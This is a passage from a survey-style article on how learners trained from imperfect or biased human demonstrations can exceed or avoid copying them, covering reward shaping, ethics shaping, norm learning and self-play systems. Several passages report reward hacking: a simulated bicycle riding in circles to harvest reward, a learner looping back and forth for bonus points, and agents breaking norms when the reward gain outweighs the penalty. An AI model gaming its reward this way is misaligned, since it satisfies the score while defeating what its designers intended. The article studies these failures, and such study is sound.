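where Q is calculated from r + εᵢ. A small εᵢ means high *accuracy*, and a large βᵢ means high *precision*. An archer whose arrows all land close together but left of the target has precision without accuracy. Low precision corresponds to noise, and low accuracy to a systematic bias of one person's own.

IRLEED estimates r and every εᵢ and βᵢ together, giving more precise demonstrators more influence over r. The only extra information it needs is who gave each demonstration. On a small grid with five simulated demonstrators, its policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The gain was largest when demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, a case that a model with noise alone gets wrong.

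The tests with human data are less impressive. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games with recordings of a trained program. IRLEED did better here than other learners but not better than its demonstrators. On Space Invaders it scored 910, compared with 755 for the method it builds on, an average of 1,285 for the program's recordings and an average of 1,801 for the people's. Part of the difficulty was that the human recordings came from web browsers, with different colours and timing. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

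### Beating every demonstration on every measure

A learner trained on a single inferred reward may excel at one thing and neglect another. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* by comparing the learner with the demonstrations on several costs at once. They draw on Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, which holds that people facing a hard task often settle for behaviour they find acceptable instead of looking for the best. The learner aims for behaviour the demonstrators would also find acceptable, without knowing their exact standards.

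Its training objective is *subdominance*, a measure from earlier work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. For a learner's run ξ and a demonstration d, it is

Σₖ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(d)) + 1),

where fₖ is the k-th cost and 1/αₖ is the margin by which the learner should win on it. Suppose a demonstration takes 12 seconds and stops 2 metres from the line, while the learner takes 10 seconds and stops 2.5 metres away. With both α values at 1, the time term is zero because the learner wins by more than the margin, and the distance term is 1.5. All the pressure to improve therefore falls on distance. Demonstrations that the learner already beats by the margin stop influencing training, so the better ones take over without anybody ranking them.

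When subdominance reaches zero, the learner's run is acceptable to the demonstrator under any standard that weighs these costs and never treats a higher cost as better. The designer must still supply the costs and their directions, as in Syed and Schapire's game. One version of the method learns the costs from demonstrations labeled acceptable or unacceptable, but it loses the formal guarantee.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues found that T-REX kept a simulated pole balanced almost perfectly, scoring 199, but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators did, so it was much less likely than a typical demonstration to beat another demonstration on every measure. Their method scored about as well and beat demonstrations on every measure far more often. With human demonstrations of a simulated moon landing, the main version of their method averaged 193 points, while all five rival methods had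 negative averages. Three of the five versions of their method also had negative averages, so its success depended on the details of training.

### Criticism in words

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, argue that scores omit what went wrong and how to fix it. Their method labels every recorded action with a sentence or two giving the stage of the task, whether the action is good and how the movement should change. The labels come from rules that the researchers wrote for each task. A small language model, trained on both expert and poor demonstrations, learns to predict the label from the situation and the action. The policy then learns to copy the experts, with an added penalty whenever its own action makes the label for the expert's action less likely.

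On a task where a robot arm puts a lid on a box, this raised a simple clone's success rate from 54.8% to 80.4%. When the language model had only expert demonstrations, the rate was 59.2%, so most of the gain came from contrasting good actions with bad ones. The evidence that the words themselves helped is less clear. Replacing the sentences with category codes for the same information gave 82.0% on this task, but sentences did better on a two-block pushing task, by 47.2% to 40.4%.

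The accuracy of the criticism mattered more. When OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, wrote the labels for the lid task, success fell to 55.2%, about the same as with the original labels shuffled at random. Its advice on movement matched the rules only 18.8% of the time. A newer model might do better, but better labels would not change the target, because the penalty disappears once the policy matches the experts. The method uses poor demonstrations to bring the policy closer to the experts' level, and nothing in it pushes the policy beyond that level. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels may carry biases from their source.

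### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose every driver rolls through the stop sign at 5 to 15 km/h, and everyone who judges the recordings prefers the faster crossings because they save time.

T-REX would make the bias worse. Its reward would rise with speed at the line, so the learner might extend the trend and cross it faster than any of the drivers. Further comparisons from the same judges would only rule out more of the rewards that favour stopping.

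D-REX does not use judges, but its noise has a similar effect. At a junction with the four actions in case B, a clone of these drivers rolls through every time. If half its actions are random, it rolls through 62.5% of the time and stops at the line 12.5% of the time. If all its actions are random, both figures are 25%. Full stops become more common as the noise increases, so D-REX treats them as a sign of bad driving.

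Weighting and filtering can't favour stops when the demonstrations contain none. Offline reinforcement learning has no recorded stops to learn from either, and many of its methods deliberately avoid actions missing from the log because their value is uncertain. IRLEED can remove biases that differ between drivers, but here every driver has the same deviation b. The data fit equally well if the true reward is r and everyone deviates by b, or if the reward is r + b and nobody deviates. IRLEED's neural-network version penalises large deviations, which favours the second explanation and makes the bias part of the learned goal.

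In Syed and Schapire's method, the designer could break the pattern by listing full stops as good. But their guarantee requires the learner to do at least as well as the drivers on every feature, including progress. If stopping costs time, the learner can stop only if it makes up that time elsewhere. Subdominance creates the same conflict between costs. Training can trade a slightly slower trip for a much lower speed at the line, but the result is then no longer certain to satisfy the drivers. The drivers' approval is also a poor standard if they endorse the fault as a norm.

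Language critiques also fail, but less obviously. If the people writing the rules think rolling through is fine, the labels will be positive. But suppose the rules correctly classify it as a mistake, while all the expert demonstrations still contain it. The policy is penalised for failing to reproduce the label that the expert's action received, even if that label is a criticism. A policy that stopped would therefore be penalised for making the criticism less likely. Accurate labels would help only if somebody first used them to choose which demonstrations counted as expert.

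A ranker from outside the group who objects to rolling stops could do more with the same recordings. They would rank the drive at 5 km/h above the one at 15 km/h, and T-REX could then learn a reward that favours stopping completely. This works because the drivers broke the rule to different degrees. If they had all crossed at 10 km/h, even an unbiased ranker would have had no difference in speed to rank.

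## How can rewards be shaped by human behaviour without copying it?

If every recorded driver rolls through a stop sign at the same speed, no way of sorting or weighting the recordings will produce a full stop. A reinforcement learner can still discover how to stop by trying actions that nobody demonstrated, but this can take a very long time. Engineers can shorten the search by turning human behaviour into extra reward, though this may also change what the learner learns to do. Some forms of this shaping cannot change which policy is best, which protects the learner from bad demonstrations. Others change the best policy on purpose, to teach norms that the task reward leaves out.

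### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. This was an early case of reward hacking, in which a learner scores highly without doing what its designers wanted.

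Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a numerical example. A learner loses 1 point for every move, gets 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. A step forward followed by a step back therefore earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, the learner can earn unlimited points by going back and forth forever, so it has no reason to finish.

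Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. Whenever the learner moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's example, the states on the way to the goal could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3. Going forward and then back therefore earns (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2 points, the same as with no shaping.

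The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The final potential is multiplied by γᵀ, which shrinks to zero if the run goes on forever. If the run ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left. It depends only on where the learner starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

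Suppose the designer of the stop-sign car forgets the penalty for driving through, then assigns a potential of 10 to standing still at the line and 0 to every other state. The car gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 points when it stops. When it moves off a second later it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The two cancel, so stopping still returns 7.7 and driving through 14.3, however large the potential is. A large enough ordinary bonus would make stopping the better policy, because the car would not lose it when it moved off.

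Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of change is safe in every environment. Any other added term may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The 2022 paper *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

The theorem holds however good or bad the potentials are. Ideally, each state's potential would equal the best return available from it, because the learner would then need to look only one step ahead. But as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out, calculating those returns means solving the task first. It proposes using the learner's current estimates as the potentials. A rough guess could also come from people who have done the task.

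### Demonstrations as advice

*Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) turned recorded behaviour into a potential. For each action a in each state s, the method found the most similar state in which the demonstrator had taken the same action. The potential was 1 if that state was identical to s and fell towards 0 as the two became less similar. The learner therefore received advice only near the demonstrated route.

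They tested the method on a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, using a single run as the demonstration. The demonstrators were a poorly trained program (averaging 962 points), a simple hand-written program (1,250), a person (1,924) and a nearly optimal program (2,619). With all four, the shaped learner matched or beat the alternatives, which included cloning and reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The worst clones came from the person and the best from the hand-written program, although the person had scored over 50% more. People react more slowly than programs and often pause to assess the situation, so their actions were hard to summarise as a policy, though still useful as hints.

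Brys and colleagues found a case where cloning did better than shaping. The learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and 5% of the steps in its demonstrations were random. With the longest demonstrations, of 4,096 steps, cloning did better because the clone smoothed out the random moves. The shaping potential depends only on the closest matching record, so an accidental move counts as much as one the demonstrator repeated a hundred times. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2015) found that a potential built from an inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations than this kind.

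Brys and colleagues gave potentials to actions as well as states, and wrote that this too preserves the order of the policies. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, explain that it does so only with a correction. When the potential depends on the action, the sum above leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action the learner chooses. Suppose braking is worth 8 points and coasting 6, and the demonstrations give braking a potential of 5 and coasting 0. The learner's estimates settle at 8 − 5 = 3 for braking and 6 − 0 = 6 for coasting, so it would coast, even though both the task reward and the demonstrations favour braking. To choose correctly, it has to add the potential back to each estimate before comparing them.

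With that correction, Wu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole. Some of the demonstrations lifted the peg much too high, and others pushed it away from the best path at points it had to pass through. Both versions of their shaped learner still found the best policy. They compared these with a learner that maximised the task reward but was penalised directly for departing from the demonstrations. It found the best policy with one weighting of the two goals but not with another. The researchers used only a nearly optimal demonstration on a real arm, so the evidence about flawed demonstrations comes from simulation.

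Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023) made a similar comparison in *D-Shape*, using square grids where the learner lost a point for every step until it reached the opposite corner. The learner saw one demonstration, which in the worst case ended 12 steps from the right place. When they used the demonstration as a potential, the learner reached the best possible return every time. They also tried an ordinary penalty for distance from the demonstrator's position, which worked at moderate weights. But at the highest weight they tried, following the demonstrator mattered more than finishing, and the learner moved away from the best return.

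### What the theorem does not protect against

These experiments support the claim that a learner can use human guidance without being bound by it, at least on small tasks. But the theorem concerns the best policy, which a learner may not reach. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of what each action is worth. A bad demonstration therefore gives the learner inaccurate starting estimates that it must correct through experience.

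Suppose bad advice makes the right action in some state look 10 points worse than it is, and each trial of that action removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 trials, the error is below 1 point. But while the action looks bad, the learner will try it only when exploring. If it explores on 5% of its visits to that state, choosing among three actions at random, 22 trials will take about 1,300 visits. If training ends sooner, the learner may still be following the bad advice. Large neural networks may never reach the best policy. Wu and colleagues warn that a potential with sharp peaks around the recorded actions can leave the learner stuck with a mediocre policy.

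Potentials can also affect which policy a learner settles on when several are equally good. On a 20 by 20 grid, there are billions of shortest routes between opposite corners, but Wang and colleagues' learner mostly kept to the one it had seen demonstrated, along the bottom and right edges. That preference is harmless on an empty grid, but a similar one could be harmful if the demonstrator were the driver described earlier, who gives way to white pedestrians more readily than to black ones. If the task reward is the same either way, discriminating and not discriminating are both optimal, and the theorem doesn't prevent the learner from settling on the policy it was shown. Potential-based shaping lets the learner discard human habits that reduce its task reward, but a prejudice may not reduce it.

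A potential also cannot supply a norm that the designer forgot. If the stop-sign car has no penalty for driving through, the theorem guarantees that driving through remains the best policy, even if every recorded driver stopped. To teach the car to stop, the human data would have to change the best policy.

### Wu and Lin's ethics shaping

Wu and Lin's method, *ethics shaping*, aims to use human behaviour to shape a robot's rewards without having the robot copy it. The method compares the robot's behaviour with a large body of ordinary human behaviour, then rewards the robot for doing what people almost always do and penalises it for doing what they almost never do. This fills gaps left by the robot's designer. In their example, the designer of a shopping robot has thought about finding items and paying for them, but not about helping a lost child.

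The first step is to build a *human policy*, Pr_H(a | s), from the recorded behaviour. Wu and Lin borrow a formula from research on human feedback, which treats each record as a vote for the one right action in that state:

Pr_H(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Δ(a) is the number of votes for action a, adjusted so that the values in each state average zero. C is how far the designer trusts each vote, and Wu and Lin set it to 0.95. Dividing one action's formula by another's shows that each extra vote multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which here is 19. If three people turned left and two turned right, the human policy turns left 95% of the time.

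Next, the method compares this policy with the learner's current one, Pr_Q(a | s). It measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ Pr_Q(a | s) log [Pr_Q(a | s) / Pr_H(a | s)],

and adds a reward H(s, a) according to two thresholds, a low one τₙ and a high one τₚ:

- If people take the action with a probability below τₙ and the learner is more likely to take it than they are, then H = −cₙD.
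- If people take the action with a probability above τₚ and the learner is less likely to take it than they are, then H = +cₚD.
- In all other cases, H = 0.

The designer sets the strength of the penalty with cₙ and the strength of the bonus with cₚ. The range between the thresholds is meant to leave the learner free where people's behaviour shows no clear rule.

Suppose the human policy stops at a sign with probability 0.95, while the learner stops with probability 0.1. Then D is about 2.4. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, and cₙ and cₚ both equal to 1, the learner loses 2.4 points for driving through and gains 2.4 for stopping. Once the learner stops 90% of the time, D is only 0.02 and the shaping has almost disappeared. If driving through still earns more task reward, the learner can then drift back towards it until the penalty grows again.

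H is not a difference of potentials, so no later penalty cancels the learner's bonus for an ethical act. H can therefore change which policy is best, as Wu and Lin need it to.

### The three experiments

Wu and Lin tested their method by adding it to SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and comparing the result with SARSA alone. In each task, the reward left out something a decent person would care about. The human data came from simulated people who followed rules Wu and Lin wrote.

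| Task | Task reward | Rule in the human data | Effect of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | 20 for reaching the milk, −1 for any other step | Comfort crying babies, avoid the others | More babies comforted, fewer hurt |
| Driving and Avoiding | −20 per collision, +0.5 for driving straight | Avoid injured cats first, then collisions | Fewer cats hit, no significant change in collisions |
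| Driving and Rescuing | As above | Pick up elderly people stranded in traffic | More people rescued, slightly lower reward, little change in collisions |

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, while moving onto any other baby's square hurts it. The simulated people wandered at random, but when they were next to a baby, they comforted it if it was crying and avoided it if it wasn't, each with a probability of 0.95.

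The robot has 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, all equally good if it is rewarded only for arriving quickly. Potential-based shaping could have steered it towards a harmless one, but could not have made it worthwhile to take even one extra step to reach a crying baby. Ethics shaping can do both, and Wu and Lin found that it had little effect on how quickly the robot learned to reach the milk.

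The robot also comforted more babies than the simulated people, who wandered at random and responded only to babies directly beside them. Reinforcement learning carries the value of a reward back to the steps that lead to it, so the robot could plan a route past several crying babies. This is an advantage over cloning, which would have copied the people's random wandering.

### Did the learner escape human errors?

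Wu and Lin conclude from this result that ethics shaping, unlike apprenticeship learning, allows a learner "not to be biased by inadequate decisions of human beings". This was their answer to Arnold and colleagues' objection about inherited bias. The experiment does not support a conclusion this broad.

The simulated people had almost no bias to pass on. They wandered without planning and ignored each rule 5% of the time, but these lapses were independent, so voting removes nearly all of them. If the data contain five visits to a square beside a crying baby, there is only about a 0.1% chance that most of them are lapses. An imitation learner that always took the most common action would also correct these lapses. Wu and Lin did not include an imitation learner in their comparison, so the experiments cannot show that ethics shaping inherits less bias than imitation does.

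In the driving task Driving and Avoiding, the simulated drivers ranked avoiding cats above avoiding collisions, which many people would consider a bad priority. The learner hit fewer cats without a significant increase in collisions, perhaps because its task reward deducted 20 points for each collision. This suggests that a task reward can limit the effect of a questionable human priority if it penalises the harm that priority could cause.

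When the task reward leaves out a harm, the human data determine whether the learner avoids it. In Wu and Lin's driving tasks, the learner runs over an injured cat or picks up a stranded person by the same manoeuvre, passing through their position on the road, and the task reward covers neither. The learner came to avoid this manoeuvre with cats and seek it out with stranded people because the simulated drivers did. Nothing in the method would have stopped it from learning to hit the cats if the drivers had aimed at them.

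The same problem arises with stop signs. Of 100 case B drivers, 50 rolled through, 40 stopped at the line and 10 stopped past it. Rolling through leads stopping at the line by ten votes, so the formula puts the odds in its favour at 19¹⁰ to 1, or about 6 trillion to 1. At any practical threshold, stopping at the line then counts as something people almost never do, although 40% of the drivers did it. The learner loses points for stopping at the line and may gain points for rolling through.

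The penalty also grows with the amount of data. With cₙ at 1, a learner that always stopped would lose about 29 points each time. With 1,000 drivers who split in the same proportions, it would lose about 294, far more than the designer's 50-point penalty for driving through. A designer could reduce the penalty for stopping by choosing a smaller cₙ or placing less trust in each vote. With C at 0.51, a lead of ten votes gives odds of only 1.5 to 1. Using the drivers' actual frequencies would also help, since 40% lies between the thresholds. But even this version would penalise stopping if almost no drivers stopped.

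Wu and Lin partly guard against inheriting human bias by requiring data from people pursuing many different goals, so that habits tied to one goal will not dominate. If commuters in a hurry roll through stop signs but delivery drivers, tourists and learners stop, mixing their data corrects the bias, but this does not work for a habit that all these groups share.

It can also treat harmless habits as ethical rules. If 26 people pass a bench on the left and 24 on the right, the formula gives odds of 19² = 361 to 1 in favour of the left. With a lower threshold of 1%, a robot that went right would receive a penalty.

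Wu and Lin suggest handling norms that depend on what happened earlier, such as taking turns to merge, by keeping a running queue of recent human actions for each state, so that the penalties change when people's behaviour does. That would help with a norm that changes from one year to the next, but it does not solve the merging problem, because the human policy still depends only on the current state.

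### Adding rules to the human data

Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid relying on the majority alone. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) argues that in most work on machine ethics, researchers have either written all the rules by hand or had the system learn everything from data. It recommends combining stated moral principles with reinforcement learning. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat the task and ethics as separate objectives and look for ways to guarantee that the learner behaves ethically. For the stop-sign car, this would mean making the reward for stopping large enough to outweigh the time saved by driving through. Somebody still has to specify the ethical reward, and if it is wrong, the guarantee does not ensure ethical behaviour.

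*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with norms learned from data. The written rules cover law and safety, and the learner cannot break them because the system replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The learned norms cover matters such as how sharply to accelerate. The learner can break these, but doing so lowers its *reputation*, w, a number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies positive task rewards by w and negative ones by 2 − w, so a learner with a low reputation gets smaller rewards and larger penalties.

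A violation lowers w at once, to zero if it is serious enough. After that, w rises with each acceptable action by

α(e^w − 1) + 0.001,

until it reaches 1 again. A small α makes the recovery slow, and the choice of α matters a great deal. In a small grid where the social norm was to keep off the grass, Varys and colleagues calculated the returns of different routes to a goal worth 100 points. When reputation recovered in four steps, a route across the grass returned 86 points and the route around it returned 67. The learner could trespass, restore its reputation and still collect the full prize. When recovery took nine steps, the best route across the grass returned only 27.

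*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns about this kind of behaviour. It argues that methods which penalise violations or add ethical rewards implicitly assume the learner will try to comply in good faith. A reward maximiser will instead break a norm whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

Varys and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing the stop-sign worry. A car had to cross a simulated junction where another vehicle had priority, and its task reward was higher the faster it went. The learned norms came from simulated drivers who sometimes broke the speed limit but stopped to let the other vehicle pass. These drivers took about 22 seconds to cross.

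With only the written rules, the learner crossed in 15 seconds. It obeyed the law but avoided having to wait by accelerating hard, which no driver in the data did. With only the learned norms, it crossed in about 16 seconds. It accelerated much like the drivers and broke the speed limit as they did, then slowed near the junction and crossed without stopping.

The second learner's two faults had different causes. It inherited the speeding from its human data. The more dangerous fault was driving across the junction, where the drivers in the data had stopped. The learner did this because the reward for speed outweighed the damage to its reputation.

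With both the rules and the learned norms, and with reputation recovering slowly enough, the car crossed in 22.5 seconds. Its driving did not differ significantly from the simulated drivers' (p = 0.42). The speed limit removed the speeding inherited from the drivers, but only because someone had written the limit in as a rule. As Varys and colleagues acknowledge, the system cannot distinguish antisocial behaviour from social behaviour if both are legal and appear in the data. If the drivers habitually cut in front of cyclists without breaking a rule, the learner could do so too.

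Driving like the average person is also a modest standard for ethical behaviour. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that the turn to reinforcement learning has pushed aside the philosophical work that used to guide machine ethics. They use metanormative theory, which studies the nature of norms and of reasons for action, to develop clearer criteria for when a reinforcement learner's behaviour counts as moral.

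### Learning norms from what works

Another way to avoid copying the majority is to ask which human behaviour leads to good results. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points, lost points for changing speed and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision wiped out both scores and cost the vehicle's player 100 points and the pedestrian's 150.

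The researchers sorted 3,456 of these encounters by the two players' combined score, then looked for what distinguished the successes from the failures. They found three principles. In good encounters, it became clear early who would go first. One player claimed priority while the other gave way, instead of both racing or both holding back. And the player with the advantage, for example in position or speed, usually went first.

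Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions of five language models, then trained smaller, faster models to follow them in live games with people. With the principles, the total score was nearly four times that of the baseline strategy and 43% higher than when two people played each other. The models learned from people but outperformed them because the scores showed which human behaviour was worth following, whereas a vote like Wu and Lin's would also have counted the failures.

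This approach still depends on what the score measures. Even when both players started from equal positions, the vehicle was more likely to go first, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. They treat giving way in such cases as part of good coordination, and it did improve the combined score in this game. On a real road, a car that followed the same principle would expect pedestrians to give way because they would be hurt more in a crash. The combined score cannot reveal this bias because it measures the players' total points, not how those points are divided between them.

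## What have systems trained by reward achieved beyond human examples?

Yang and colleagues used a score to find out which human behaviour was worth following. Other researchers have kept the score and dropped most or all of the human examples, which tests more directly what the examples contribute. Their comparisons cover board games, mathematics, driving and robotics. Most measure how well a system does its task, and few bear on whether it has fewer human biases.

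### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind had trained it partly on human games and partly on games it played against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts this hybrid design with the simpler design of its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and after three days of playing itself it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

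AlphaGo Zero's training repeats a short loop:

1. For the current position, a neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to look ahead, spending most of its time on promising moves, and produces improved probabilities.
3. The program picks its moves from the improved probabilities until the game ends. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1.
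4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's, and its estimates towards the actual results.

Step 4 trains the network's move choices with the cloning objective again, raising log π(a | s) for the moves the search preferred. The demonstrator is now the program's own search, which improves as the network does, whereas a human record stays only as good as the people who made it.

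DeepMind also trained a network of the same kind on games between strong human players. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares the two networks. The human-trained one played better at first. After about 15 hours, the self-taught one was better at predicting who would win a game, and after about 20 hours it was the stronger player. The human-trained network remained better throughout at predicting which move an expert would choose, even though the self-taught one ended up some 500 rating points stronger. With a gap that large, the stronger side should score about 95% over many games.

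Choosing the network that more closely resembled experts would therefore have meant choosing the weaker player. The comparison doesn't show how much of the human-trained network's weakness came from misjudgements that experts share and how much came from its own errors in copying them.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from reward because its rules define the reward exactly and a computer can play millions of games quickly and without risk. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi, which have the same advantages.

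### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Mathematics problems with known answers offer a similar reward. Engineers often teach a language model to reason by having it imitate worked solutions, but the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage when it trained R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that relying on human reasoning traces "introduces cognitive biases" and limits a model to the level of its examples. It adds that people's written solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that a learner needs to see.

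R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for programming problems, whether the code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model placed its reasoning between the required markers, but neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training then compared their rewards using a version of the advantage:

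A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, ignoring the format reward, and each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 98% of the time with a question that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts. The method therefore needs a starting model that already finds some right answers.

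During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own steps, although it received no specific reward for doing so.

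Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a model trained by imitation, though it skipped a second round. DeepSeek had trained this base model to predict 14.8 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, which is behavioural cloning of the people who wrote them. The text included many worked solutions and some answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

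Training on correct answers alone also left weaknesses in areas the reward did not cover. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

DeepSeek brought back human-style examples for the next model, R1, mainly to make it more pleasant to use. The researchers collected correct and readable solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Most of the reasoning in these examples thus came from a model trained by reward, while people supplied the manner. DeepSeek trained its base model on a few thousand of them, then alternated between rewards and further examples. These are some of the scores at each stage:

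| Test | R1-Zero | First examples | First reward training | More examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Training on the first examples produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training reversed the decline on AIME, but R1 never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion that human patterns limit a model, but the training stages changed several things at once, including adding a reward for keeping to a single language, which by itself slightly lowered performance.

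DeepSeek's results show that a model can reason more accurately without imitating human solutions in its later training. But none of these tests measures cognitive bias, so they leave the company's claim about bias untested. A model could solve every AIME problem and still rate a job applicant lower because of a foreign name.

### Driving without human paths

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by researchers at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, applies the idea to driving. Their system has a *teacher*, which learns by reward in a simulator, and a *student*, which drives from camera images and learns by copying the teacher.

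The teacher starts with random parameters and practises in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. The simulator tells it the exact positions of other road users, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. Its reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110).

Here h is a penalty for a serious safety failure, d is 1 if that failure ends the run and 0 otherwise, and g is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six q terms score safety, compliance with rules and comfort from 0 to 1, and 110 is the number of steps in a full run. Multiplying the scores prevents five good ones from making up for a bad one. With five perfect scores and one of 0.2, the product is 0.2, whereas the average would be 0.87.

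Human driving logs supply only the starting scenes and the goals. Each goal is a place the recorded driver reached shortly afterwards, but the teacher has to find its own way there. The designers' assumptions about good driving still enter through the reward.

On nuPlan, a benchmark that runs recorded scenes in simulation, the teacher outscored a replay of the human driving in all six settings. In three of them, the other vehicles react to the car but the replay cannot respond to them, so the other three settings give a fairer comparison.

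The student scored 94.8 on the first version of NAVSIM without learning from any human paths, level with the human drivers. Adding simulated training data raised its score to 95.3. The imitation planners that Lian and colleagues listed scored 84.0 and 88.1, but their designs also differ from DriveZero's in other ways. In Xiaomi's own, closer comparison, students that learned from the teacher did better than students that learned from human paths, provided that the teacher also demonstrated how to reach alternative goals in the same scene. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied examples, since a log records only one path per scene.

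DriveZero's half-point lead over human drivers does not mean that it drives more safely. The human drivers already had perfect collision and road-keeping scores, so DriveZero could gain only on other items, such as progress. It also learned to rank its candidate paths using targets from the benchmark's family of scoring rules, which the human drivers had not practised for. In addition, this version of NAVSIM does not check whether drivers obey traffic lights.

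Most developers still train partly on human driving. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write that systems usually learn first by imitating competent drivers, then through reward training on rare and dangerous situations. They write that imitation tends to reproduce "human-style biases", while rewards for safety can push a system past human performance. They add that badly designed rewards and unrealistic simulators can limit how much of the improvement carries over to real roads.

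### Robots that improve by practice

Robots handling real objects cannot practise in thousands of worlds at once. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) say that learning from scratch on hardware is too expensive and unsafe for tasks such as folding a box. Their robots first imitated people who operated them remotely, then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers initially collected attempts in batches and retrained the policy between batches. In a shorter final stage, the policy learned directly from its latest attempts. For most tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded.

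These are the success rates for some of the tasks, in per cent:

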